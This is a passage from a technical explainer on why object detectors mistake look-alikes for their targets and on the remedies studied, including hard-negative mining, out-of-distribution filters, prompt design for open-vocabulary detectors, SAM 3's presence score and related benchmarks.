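Most background is easy to tell from a barn, so a random sample of it teaches a detector little about roads. Hard-negative mining uses the detector's own mistakes to choose better examples:

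1. Train the detector on labelled targets and a sample of background.
2. Run it on images that contain no targets.
3. Collect everything it reports, since every detection in these images is a false alarm.
4. Add these false alarms to the training data as background and train the detector again.
5. Repeat until it makes few new mistakes.

The three-feature barn rule needed two rounds of this, one for the road and one for the pond.

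Kah-Kay Sung and Tomaso Poggio used this procedure in the 1990s to train a face detector. Almost anything can be a non-face, and with mining they didn't have to guess which non-faces would matter. Later researchers built the selection into training. In online hard example mining, which Abhinav Shrivastava and colleagues introduced in 2016, the network scores many regions of each training image but learns only from those with the largest errors.

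Focal loss, which Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps all the regions but gives the easy ones much less weight. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, a common version of the formula is:

focal loss = −(1 − p)² × ln p

Suppose the training data has 100,000 patches of field, which the network rejects with p = 0.99, and ten patches of road, for which p is only 0.1. With the ordinary loss, −ln p, the roads contribute about 2% of the total error. With focal loss, they contribute more than 99%, so training concentrates on them.

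Mining fails if the "empty" images contain unlabelled targets, because the detector is then trained to reject the objects it should find. Suppose labellers missed 50 of the county's 1,000 barns. A detector that finds 95% of barns will report about 48 of those 50, along with the 999 false alarms. Barns would then make up almost 5% of the collected negatives, although unlabelled barns make up only 0.005% of the patches marked as empty.

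Choosing only the most confident mistakes can bring in more real barns that were never labeled, because real barns tend to get high scores. Bad labels accounted for half of the confident background errors that Bolya and colleagues examined. Online mining and focal loss have the same weakness, because they emphasize examples with large errors and a missed label also produces a large error.

Like GH-ESD, mining also finds only the look-alikes in the images that developers search.

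### Known objects in the "unknown" photographs

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) chose negative examples by type instead of collecting a detector's mistakes. They later extended the work in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026). They used two YOLO detectors, one trained on the 20 VOC classes and the other on BDD100K driving scenes.

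The researchers first audited the standard test for unknown objects. Its photographs are supposed to contain no known objects, so every detection in them counts as false. They ran a detector that recognises more than 500 kinds of object on the 1,852 test photographs from Open Images. It found 220 objects of known classes, such as cars, in 104 of the photographs. These made up about 13% of everything the tested detectors reported, so the test was counting many correct detections as mistakes.

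The errors made filters look worse than they were, raising the false-positive rate at 95% recall by 9.9 percentage points for the VOC detector and 5.6 points for the BDD100K detector. Montoya and colleagues independently found people and dining tables in photographs that supposedly contained only unknown objects. The tables had gone unnoticed because labellers had marked only the cutlery and food on them.

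Conversely, about 17% of the photographs of known objects in BDD100K and 9% of those in VOC also contained an unknown object. Evaluators use these photographs to set a filter's cut-off so that it keeps 95% of detections, which means it may reject 50 out of 1,000. If it correctly rejects 30 camels that the detector reported as horses, only 20 rejections are left for the other detections. The evaluators then have to loosen the cut-off, which lets more look-alikes through.

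Unusual members of a known class, such as oddly shaped birds, have a similar effect. Removing them from the test lowered one filter's false-positive rate from 54% to 45%. But a user would want the detector to find an oddly shaped bird, so removing such examples makes the test easier without making it more realistic. He and colleagues recommend reporting results with and without them.

The audit's figures are estimates, because they depend on another detector that makes its own mistakes. For their own experiments, the researchers built two sets of about 1,000 photographs each, one similar to the known classes and one very different from them. They inspected the photographs by hand.

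### Training on objects that resemble the target

To choose the negatives, He and colleagues asked a language model, DeepSeek-R1, for kinds of object that resemble the detector's classes but don't belong to them. They checked its suggestions and took about 2,000 matching photographs from Caltech 256, a collection sorted by object type. They then ran another detector on these photographs and removed any in which it found a known object, to avoid training on unlabelled targets.

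The researchers trained each detector for another 20 passes through its original images and the new ones, treating everything in the new ones as background:

total error = error on original images + λ × error on new images

λ sets how much the new images count. The test used kinds of objects that were not in the new images, so a detector could not do well just by learning to reject the listed kinds.

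The table shows the number of false detections in the new test sets. The filter compares each detection with the most similar examples from the known classes and rejects it if even those are too different.

| Detector and test objects | Original | Filter only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, near | 708 | 297 | 145 | 78 |
| BDD100K, far | 641 | 290 | 136 | 83 |
| VOC, near | 991 | 424 | 364 | 195 |
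| VOC, far | 431 | 176 | 140 | 87 |

Fine-tuning and the filter together reduced the BDD100K detector's false detections by 88%, compared with 79% for fine-tuning alone and 56% for the filter alone. The benefits overlap, since the filter removed 58% of the original detector's near errors but only 46% of those that remained after fine-tuning.

The extended version also tested other designs. Fine-tuning alone reduced near errors on BDD100K by 85% for Faster R-CNN and 69% for RT-DETR, and on VOC by 44% and 58% respectively.

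### What fine-tuning costs

He and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy, measured by mean average precision (mAP, the average precision averaged over all classes), fell by about one percentage point. The next table, from the extended version, shows how the result depended on the choice of negatives. The researchers ranked the candidate negatives by using CLIP to compare their names with those of the known classes.

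| Negatives used for BDD100K | mAP | Near errors | Far errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 770 | 574 |
| Chosen by the language model | 25.1% | 219 | 93 |
| Three most similar names per class | 24.6% | 143 | 60 |
| Three least similar names per class | 25.2% | 226 | 108 |

The most similar negatives removed the most errors and reduced accuracy the most. But even the least similar ones removed 71% of the near errors. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the detector less likely to report anything, and less from training it to distinguish targets from look-alikes.

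Wu and colleagues report an overall error reduction of 91% for a YOLO detector on BDD100K, compared with 88% in the first version. Fine-tuning alone removed at most 85% of the errors in the table above, so the higher figure probably also includes the effect of a filter. The two versions start from different numbers of near and far errors, so the extra three points may not mean that the method improved.

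A small fall in mAP can hide a larger fall in recall. To adapt their method to Faster R-CNN, the researchers first made the detector discard any box that scored higher as background than as the reported class. On BDD100K, this change alone raised precision from 61% to 76% and lowered recall from 72% to 64%, while mAP fell only from 26.4% to 25.2%. The lost detections included some distant and partly hidden cars, which a driver-assistance system may need to find.

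### A hundred photographs of horses

Developers can use the same method against a single look-alike once they know about it. The BDD100K detector mistook horses for pedestrians, so He and colleagues collected about 1,000 photographs of horses, fine-tuned the detector on 100 of them and tested it on the rest. False pedestrian detections fell from more than 1,000 to about 300. Results were similar for monkeys and cattle.

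In a separate test on 1,500 horse photographs, training on 64 examples removed more than 60% of the false detections, and training on 200 removed more than 80%. Further examples made little difference. The correction needs few examples, but the photographs contained none of the detector's targets, so the test couldn't measure whether the detector also became worse at finding people beside horses.

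Even with both fine-tuning and the filter, the VOC detector still mistook some look-alikes for its targets. It labeled a white tiger cub as a cat, a narrow bench as a chair, a plant with a birdlike posture as a bird, and a bear sculpture in clothes as a person. In other cases, the setting seemed to matter more than the object. The detector labeled a monkey on green grass as a bird and a drilling platform at sea as a boat.

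### Filters that reject unfamiliar objects

The filter from Lee and colleagues, which rejected a giraffe but accepted a zebra, calculates how far each detection is from the nearest known class:

distance = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is a list of 2,048 numbers that describes the contents of the box, μ is the average list for the nearest known class, and Σ records how much the numbers normally vary and which ones vary together. The filter rejects the detection if the distance is unusually large for a box of that size and position.

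If the numbers vary independently, the formula simplifies to dividing each number's difference from its average by its usual variation, squaring the results, and adding them up. Suppose a barn filter uses only two numbers: the ratio of length to width, which averages 8 with a usual variation of 2, and brightness, which averages 0.7 with a usual variation of 0.1.

| Object | Length ÷ width | Brightness | Distance |
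|---|---|---|---|
| Typical barn | 8 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Section of road | 10 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Short, dark barn | 4 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Pond | 1.5 | 0.30 | 26.6 |

A cut-off of 10 removes the pond and keeps both barns, but it also keeps the road. Any cut-off low enough to remove the road would also remove the short, dark barn. Such filters measure how unusual an object is for its supposed class, so close look-alikes are the hardest for them to remove because they can be less unusual than some real targets.

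A filter can do better if it uses features in which the look-alike differs from the target. Lee and colleagues tested their filter on different layers of Faster R-CNN. It ranked a known VOC object above an unknown one 93% of the time when it used the last layer before those that only find and classify the known classes, but 60% and 65% of the time with two later layers. This fits the familiarity hypothesis, because training layers only to recognise known classes does little to preserve information about anything else.

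### How well filters work on close look-alikes

Recent tests confirm that image classifiers struggle with close look-alikes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collected 655 ImageNet photographs that belonged to none of the dataset's 1,000 classes, after experts compared each with every similar-looking class. At the usual 95% cut-off, every combination of classifier and filter tested accepted at least 51% of these photographs.

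*ICONIC-444* (2026) illustrates the cause with a plot of images from a wheat-classification task. In the plot, images of unknown kinds that differed only subtly from the known ones overlapped with several known groups. Such plots reduce many features to two dimensions, which may have created some of the overlap.

The pattern is less clear for detectors. After fine-tuning, the filter that He and colleagues used kept 61% of the VOC detector's near errors and 69% of its far errors, the reverse of what the barn example suggests. Montoya and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two shares. One likely reason is that a far object probably has something in common with a target if the detector reports it at all. The VOC detector still had more near errors than far ones after filtering because it made more of them to begin with.

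The filter from Lee and colleagues kept between 14% and 44% of false detections, depending on the training data and test photographs. These tests used the standard benchmark, so some of the "unknown" objects it kept may have been real targets. The filter in the YOLO experiments added only 0.3 milliseconds of running time and four megabytes of memory.

### Giving the detector an "unknown" class

Another option is to train the detector to report unfamiliar objects as "unknown". In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add objects such as penguins to street photographs, and labelled them all as one extra class. This could help with look-alikes, because the detector can assign them to a class other than the known ones or background.

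The image generator sometimes produced another car where the researchers had asked for a penguin. Labelling that car "unknown" would have trained the detector to reject cars, much as hard-negative mining does when a target is unlabelled, so the researchers checked each generated object with a second, text-prompted detector.

In one test, the new detector found 474 of 557 unfamiliar obstacles on roads. A detector trained without the extra class found 142, even when the researchers accepted any class name. But the new detector produced 471 false detections, compared with the other's 144, and its mAP on ordinary objects fell from 42.2% to 40.6%. The test scored how well detectors found unfamiliar obstacles, so it doesn't directly measure how often the new detector still mistook look-alikes for known objects. Ilyas and colleagues note that this kind of training works less well when the added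 objects don't resemble those the detector encounters later.

### Phones, wallets and guns

Gun detectors can mistake everyday objects for guns because people hold many of them in a similar way. *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning* (2017) describes an early attempt to solve this problem. One classifier raised 191 false alarms. After the researchers narrowed the task to pistols and added pictures of hands holding phones, pens and other objects, another version raised 11, but it found only 98 of 304 pistols (32%). The researchers changed the task and the training images together, so the drop in false alarms can't be attributed to the added pictures alone.

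A later detector from the same project found pistols more reliably but still confused them with phones, banknotes, purses and bank cards. Pérez-Hernández, Tabik and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Object Detection Binary Classifiers methodology based on deep learning* that the detector was using the way people held an object as a key feature of a pistol. The position of the student's hand may have similarly contributed to the false alert at Kenwood High School.

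They built a dataset called Sohas, with pictures of pistols, knives and these four everyday objects. They trained a detector on all six classes, then added 15 small classifiers, one to decide between each pair of classes, such as pistol and phone. A voting rule combines the classifiers' answers.

The table shows the false detections in four surveillance videos, using one of the seven voting rules.

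| Video | Threshold 10%, detector alone | Threshold 10%, with classifiers | Threshold 90%, detector alone | Threshold 90%, with classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 630 | 294 | 177 | 138 |
| 2 | 617 | 385 | 133 | 155 |
| 3 | 557 | 364 | 158 | 147 |
| 4 | 742 | 370 | 208 | 158 |
| All | 2,546 | 1,413 | 676 | 598 |

Voting rules reduced false detections by at most 56.5%, in the first video at the 10% threshold. At the 90% threshold, the gain was much smaller, and false detections in the second video rose.

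These figures measure the effect of the extra classifiers. The detector had already learned from the everyday objects in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show how much those objects helped. The counts also include harmless mistakes, such as a phone reported as a purse.

The dangerous mistakes are clearer in a separate test on cropped pictures, which used another voting rule. The classifiers labelled 14 of 406 everyday objects (3.4%) as a pistol or knife, and 6 of 764 weapons as everyday objects. These are good results for single pictures, but a camera may record a phone in hundreds of frames, and each is another chance for a false alarm. The classifiers also must assign every object to one of the six classes, so they cannot label a clarinet or a bag of crisps correctly.

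More recently, *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) also used such negatives, training a weapon detector with everyday objects such as phones and wallets as background. The detector reached an average precision of 94.7%, but that score alone can't show how much the negatives contributed.

Their system also waits until it has detected a target in several video frames before it raises an alarm. Together with other checks, this reduced the false-alarm rate for fire and smoke from 52% to 4%. Waiting removes brief errors, but it is less useful against a phone that looks like a gun in every frame.

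Body pose can also help detectors distinguish guns from look-alikes. In an example from *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025), a detector stopped mistaking a student's book for a gun when it considered the student's pose. But pose could have reinforced the error in Florida, where the student held the clarinet like a rifle.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What developers need beforehand | Effect on finding real targets | Does it help with a look-alike nobody has listed? |
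|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-negative mining | Images with no unlabelled targets | Can fall, especially if real targets slip in | Yes, if it appears in the images they search |
| Fine-tuning on similar objects | A list of similar kinds of object, with pictures | mAP fell by about one point, but recall may fall further | Partly; it reduced errors on kinds left out of training |
| Fine-tuning on one look-alike | 100 to 200 pictures of it | Unclear | Probably not much |
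| Out-of-distribution filter | Examples of the targets | About 5% of accepted detections lost at the usual setting | Yes, unless it resembles the target closely |
| "Unknown" class | Real or generated unfamiliar objects | mAP fell by 1.6 points | Partly, if it resembles the added objects |
| Pairwise classifiers | Labelled pictures of every class | Recall rose at a low threshold and barely changed at a high one | No |
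| Shape and map filters | Typical sizes and shapes, or a reliable map | Recall fell by three points for poultry barns | Yes, if its size, shape or position gives it away |
| Human review | Clear images and enough time | Falls if reviewers reject real targets | Yes, if a person can recognise it |

Raising the threshold also removes false alarms and needs no new data, so a more complicated remedy should do better. In the four gun videos, the detector alone made 1,357 false detections and found 57% of the objects at a threshold of 50%. With the classifiers added and the threshold at 10%, the system made about as many false detections (1,413) but found 81% of the objects. At least in these videos, adding the classifiers worked better than raising the threshold.

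Training the Mediterranean oil detector on look-alikes brought a less favourable trade-off, with one more slick missed for about every 25 false detections removed. That may suit a coastguard with few boats, but the same trade-off could be unacceptable for a school that relies on cameras to spot guns.

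## Do detectors that take text prompts make the same mistakes?

Most of the detectors described so far can detect only the classes their developers chose before training. An open-vocabulary detector searches for whatever a text prompt names. It learns from a far wider range of objects, so it may be able to recognize a road even when a user asks only for barns. Recent tests suggest that this ability prevents a false alarm only if the detector uses it when scoring the target.

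### Matching regions to words

An open-vocabulary detector turns the prompt into an embedding, as CLIP does, and each region of the image into another. Training brings a region's embedding close to those of the words that describe it. A simple detector of this kind compares a region with a word as Domino does, by multiplying the corresponding numbers in their embeddings and adding the results.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for clothing and one for a body, with "person" at (0.8, 0.6) and "jacket" at (1, 0).

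| Region | Match with "person" | Match with "jacket" |
|---|---|---|
| Hiker (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Jacket on the ground (1, 0) | 0.8 | 1.0 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the detector returns both the hiker and the jacket for the prompt "person". The jacket matches "jacket" better, but the detector doesn't check that match unless the word is in the prompt.

A detector prompted for something absent from an image may report a false match, because it still scores every region against the prompt and the best match may pass the threshold. If its training mostly paired images with phrases for things they contained, few of its examples had no detection as the correct output. People also tend to search for rare things, such as a missing hiker, so most of their images don't contain the target.

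### Jackets and bags reported as people

*Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem. The researchers wanted detectors that could help drones find missing people and the belongings they leave behind. They placed clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags in forests and filmed them with a handheld camera at about the height of a low-flying drone.

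Their test for false alarms used 4,400 images without people, of which 4,220 contained belongings and 180 had none. They ran four open-vocabulary detectors with the prompt "person", and again with a prompt that also named the five kinds of belongings. They then adapted each detector by training it on other forest images, always with the six-category prompt, and repeated the test. The table shows the number of false "person" detections at a threshold of 0.25.

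| Detector | "Person" only, original | "Person" only, adapted | Six categories, original | Six categories, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP | 89,942 | 27,913 | 91,457 | 3,172 |
| Grounding DINO | 3,977 | 5,172 | 1,467 | 301 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 3,686 | 3,790 | 2,642 | 1,375 |
| OWLv2 | 0 | 216 | 0 | 216 |

The original GLIP detected about 20 people per image, mostly where there was only forest. Only 6% of its false detections with the short prompt were on belongings. When the other three detectors produced false detections with that prompt, between 63% and 79% were on belongings. More than half of the labelled belongings were clothes, which usually appear on people in photographs. The detectors may therefore have learned to treat clothing as evidence of a person, but the study did not test this.

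A detector that reports a jacket as a person has raised a false alarm, but a search team would still want to know about the jacket, just as a school would want to know about a replica gun. The wrong label matters because rescuers respond differently to a person than to a clue.

The original OWLv2 raised no false alarms, partly because it generally gives low scores. At a threshold of 0.5, it found nobody even in the images with people. The same threshold can therefore be stricter for one detector than for another, so the table alone can't show which detector best separates people from jackets.

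### Why a longer prompt can help

For the adapted Grounding DINO, naming the belongings in the prompt reduced false detections of people from more than one per image to about one in every 15 images, possibly because the detector can label a jacket "clothes" once the prompt includes that word. Kim and colleagues consider this explanation consistent with their results but not proven. It can't fully explain the improvement in the adapted GLIP, because only about 4,000 of the roughly 25,000 false detections of people that the longer prompt removed had been on belongings.

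The effect also depends on the detector's design. GLIP, Grounding DINO and OmDet-Turbo combine the words of the prompt with the image before they score any boxes, so adding "clothes" can change the score for "person". OWLv2 processes each term separately and compares it with the image, so the longer prompt left its "person" detections unchanged.

Adaptation did not reliably help with the short prompt. Grounding DINO's false alarms rose by 30%, perhaps because it had trained only with the six-category prompt and the short one left out the other labels. Testing only the longer prompt would have suggested that adaptation solved most of the problem.

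Small changes in wording can also affect how well a detector finds real people. When the researchers replaced "person" with "missing person" in the long prompt, the adapted Grounding DINO's average precision fell from 64% to 39%. Naming belongings in the prompt can also make a detector miss people. At a threshold of 0.5, one of the longer prompts made the original OmDet-Turbo miss 36% of the people it had found with "person" alone. After adaptation, the largest such loss was about 2%.

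### A separate check for presence

SAM 3, which Meta released in 2025, outlines every object that matches a short phrase. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) describe two features that help the model avoid detecting objects that aren't there.

One is a presence score, which estimates whether the image contains the named concept at all. SAM 3 multiplies it by a separate score for each candidate object:

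final score = probability that the concept is present × probability that this object matches, if the concept is present

Suppose a stretch of road matches "barn" with a score of 0.8. In a photograph without barns, the presence score might be 0.2. The final score is then 0.16, below the usual threshold of 0.5, and SAM 3 discards the road. If the photograph also contains a real barn, the presence score might be 0.95. The final score is then 0.76, and SAM 3 keeps the road. So the presence score gives little protection against a look-alike beside a real target, such as the access road of a poultry farm.

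The other feature is training on hard-negative phrases, which name things that aren't in an image but that the model might detect anyway. This resembles hard-negative mining, except that the developers collect misleading phrases for an image instead of misleading images for a class. Language models propose the phrases, and some are chosen because an earlier version of SAM 3 got them wrong.

Carion and colleagues tested each feature with shorter training runs. They measured judgements of whether a concept was present with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They measured outlines with an F1 score, using only images that contained the concept.

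| Hard-negative phrases per image | Presence judgement | Outlines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 |

The first five phrases brought most of the improvement, and outline quality stayed about the same. In a separate experiment, adding the presence score improved presence judgements from 0.77 to 0.82 but lowered the outline score from 65.4 to 63.4. The combined score still rose from 50.7 to 52.2.

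People scored 0.94 at judging whether a concept was present, compared with 0.82 for SAM 3. Replacing SAM 3's presence score with one from a separate vision-language model raised the result to 0.86. The measure covers all kinds of absent concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining gap is due to look-alikes.

### When the presence check rejects real objects

The presence score can also hide objects that SAM 3 is able to locate. In *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) tested SAM 3 on photographs of glass and other transparent objects. It found something in 93% of them with the prompt "glass", but in 1% with "see-through object". Another part of the model, which marks matching pixels before the presence score is applied, located the glass almost equally well with either prompt.

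In another set, every photograph contained a camouflaged object, but SAM 3 found something in only 2% of them when asked for a "camouflaged object". Setting the presence score to 1 raised the intersection over union between SAM 3's output and the correct areas from 0.01 to 0.47, but SAM 3 could then no longer use the score to report that something was absent. SAM 3 does much better with ordinary nouns, but someone searching for a specialised target could easily mistake an empty result for evidence that the target is absent.

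SAM 3, too, can still accept the wrong object. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) introduced a test called CAFE, with 2,146 examples based on edited photographs. Each example has one correct prompt for the edited object and one that is wrong but plausible. In some, the editing makes an object look superficially like something else. Wu and colleagues report that SAM 3 and other models often accept the misleading prompt and outline the object accurately.

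### Using SAM 3 to check another detector

A model that makes mistakes can still be a useful check on a detector if the two make different mistakes. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) uses SAM 3 this way, without further training. If an ordinary detector labels an elephant as a cow, the system prompts SAM 3 to find cows in the same image. It keeps the detection only if SAM 3 finds a cow in roughly the same place, with an intersection over union of at least 0.2 and a high enough score.

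The system was tested on detectors trained on the 20 VOC classes or on BDD100K driving scenes. The table shows the false-positive rate at 95% recall for unknown objects. RONIN, the best earlier method that needed no extra training, uses an image generator to redraw the object according to its label, then compares the result with the original.

| Detector's training data | Photographs with unknown objects | RONIN | SAM3-O2D2 |
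|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | COCO | 25.4% | 6.6% |
| VOC | Open Images | 18.9% | 16.5% |
| BDD100K | COCO | 26.0% | 4.6% |
| BDD100K | Open Images | 23.3% | 5.0% |
| VOC | COCO, with known objects in the same photographs | 51.2% | 16.2% |

In the first test, the exact false-positive rate was 6.56%, and the system rejected 5.00% of detections in the photographs of known objects. The evaluators had set the threshold to produce that 5%. Most of these rejections were correct, because the original detector had chosen the wrong class or reported an object where there was none. These correct rejections made up 4.73% of all detections in the photographs. In the other 0.27%, SAM 3 failed to confirm a correctly detected object.

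In one of these failures, SAM 3 was given the prompt "chair" and missed a chair that looked more like an armchair. One look-alike that survived the check was a pineapple, which the detector had reported as a potted plant. SAM 3 made the same mistake. Checking with a second model can't remove an error that both models make, just as a second photograph didn't remove the roads in the county example.

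Some of the apparent errors came from bad labels. In one Open Images photograph that supposedly contained only unknown objects, the system correctly identified a bottle. Görnhardt and colleagues saw such labeling mistakes more often in Open Images than in COCO, which may partly explain the 16.5%.

The last row of the table is closer to ordinary use, because known and unknown objects can appear together. On VOC and COCO, the system wrongly kept 22% of small unknown objects, compared with 4% of large ones. That could be a problem for aerial mapping, where targets often cover few pixels.

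The check also depends on SAM 3 recognising the target's name. Before using it on a barn map, developers would need to know how often SAM 3 finds real poultry barns in overhead images. If SAM 3 misses most of them, the check might remove the roads only because it rejects nearly everything, including real barns.

### Giving the detector names to reject

The forest study suggested that naming look-alikes in the prompt can help. *NegAS* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) turns a similar idea into a method for detectors such as YOLO-World. A language model generates names of objects that look like the known classes but are something else. CLIP then removes the names of objects that don't resemble the known ones, and the method keeps the 20 names whose meanings are furthest from those of the known classes.

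The method uses these names to adjust the detector's prompts during training, then again to score each detection:

score = best match with a known class − best match with a name on the list

Suppose "road" is on the list for a barn detector. A road that matches "barn" at 0.7 and "road" at 0.9 scores −0.2, whereas a barn that matches them at 0.8 and 0.2 scores 0.6. A row of parked trailers that matches "barn" at 0.7 and "road" at 0.3 still scores 0.4, because "trailer" isn't on the list.

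With VOC as the known classes, NegAS reduced YOLO-World's false-positive rate at 95% recall from 21.3% to 9.9% on COCO and from 48.8% to 23.3% on Open Images. Adjusting the prompts with only the known classes lowered the rate to 13.9% on COCO but just to 47.0% on Open Images, so nearly all the improvement there came from the list.

A longer list did not always work better. The rate on COCO was 13.6% with 10 names and 15.5% with 30. If Zhang and colleagues chose 20 names because that number did best on these test photographs, the main results may somewhat overstate how well the list works.

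The names on the list were also closer in meaning to the unknown objects in COCO than to those in Open Images, where the final error rate was higher. We would expect this difference in error rates if the method works best on look-alikes that the list covers, though the two sets of photographs also differ in other ways.

### Asking a general model whether an object is there

General vision-language models answer questions about images and usually don't draw boxes, but they can make a similar mistake by reporting an absent object. Researchers call this object hallucination. *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on sets of several images, with questions such as whether any image contained a zebra.

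Average accuracy on questions about whether and where an object appeared was 62.4% for easy examples and 51.9% for hard negatives. GPT-5 scored 88.6% on the hard negatives and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.5%. Both models date from 2025, and most of the others were small, so the average is a poor guide to the best current systems.

The hard negatives also mix two kinds of image. Some scored high on CLIP similarity to the object's name, and these could include look-alikes. Others showed places where the object would normally be, such as a kitchen without a frying pan. A model that reports a pan there may be relying on the setting rather than mistaking a particular object for a pan. Min and colleagues did not report the two kinds separately.

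The number of images mattered more than either. With eight images at once, average accuracy on these questions fell to 30.0%. When the researchers asked about each image separately and combined the answers, every model they compared did better. Someone using such a model to check a detector's false alarms should therefore probably show it one image at a time.

On the narrower task of finding smoke in single frames, the six newer general models in *AI4Fire* rarely raised false alarms, but they also missed much of the smoke.

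### Fewer mistakes, or different ones?

The NegAS study also compared unmodified open-vocabulary detectors with 12 methods for detectors that have a fixed list of classes. The table shows false-positive rates at 95% recall.

| Known classes | Unknown objects | Best fixed-list method | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | COCO | 36.4% | 21.3% | 11.7% |
| VOC | Open Images | 11.3% | 48.8% | 33.4% |
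| BDD100K | COCO | 21.8% | 40.4% | 21.2% |
| BDD100K | Open Images | 7.8% | 8.2% | 21.6% |

Broader training clearly helped in the first test but not in the others. This is surprising because many of the "unknown" objects are common things that the open-vocabulary detectors had probably seen in training. They counted as unknown only because the prompt didn't name them. However, the fixed-list methods were trained specifically to reject unfamiliar objects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of broader data.

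SAM 3 provides better evidence that broad training can remove some confusions. It rejected most of the mistakes that the VOC and BDD100K detectors made, including elephants reported as cows. But it accepted a pineapple as a potted plant, and when prompted only with "person", three of the four forest detectors made most of their false detections on clothes and other belongings. In these cases, the detectors still made mistakes, but on objects that resemble the target more closely or often appear with it.

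Changing the prompt can also create new look-alikes. Developers of a detector built to find only barns can collect examples of the roads and railways that confuse it. An open-vocabulary detector has different look-alikes for every phrase, so a test with "person" may not predict how it will behave with "hiker".
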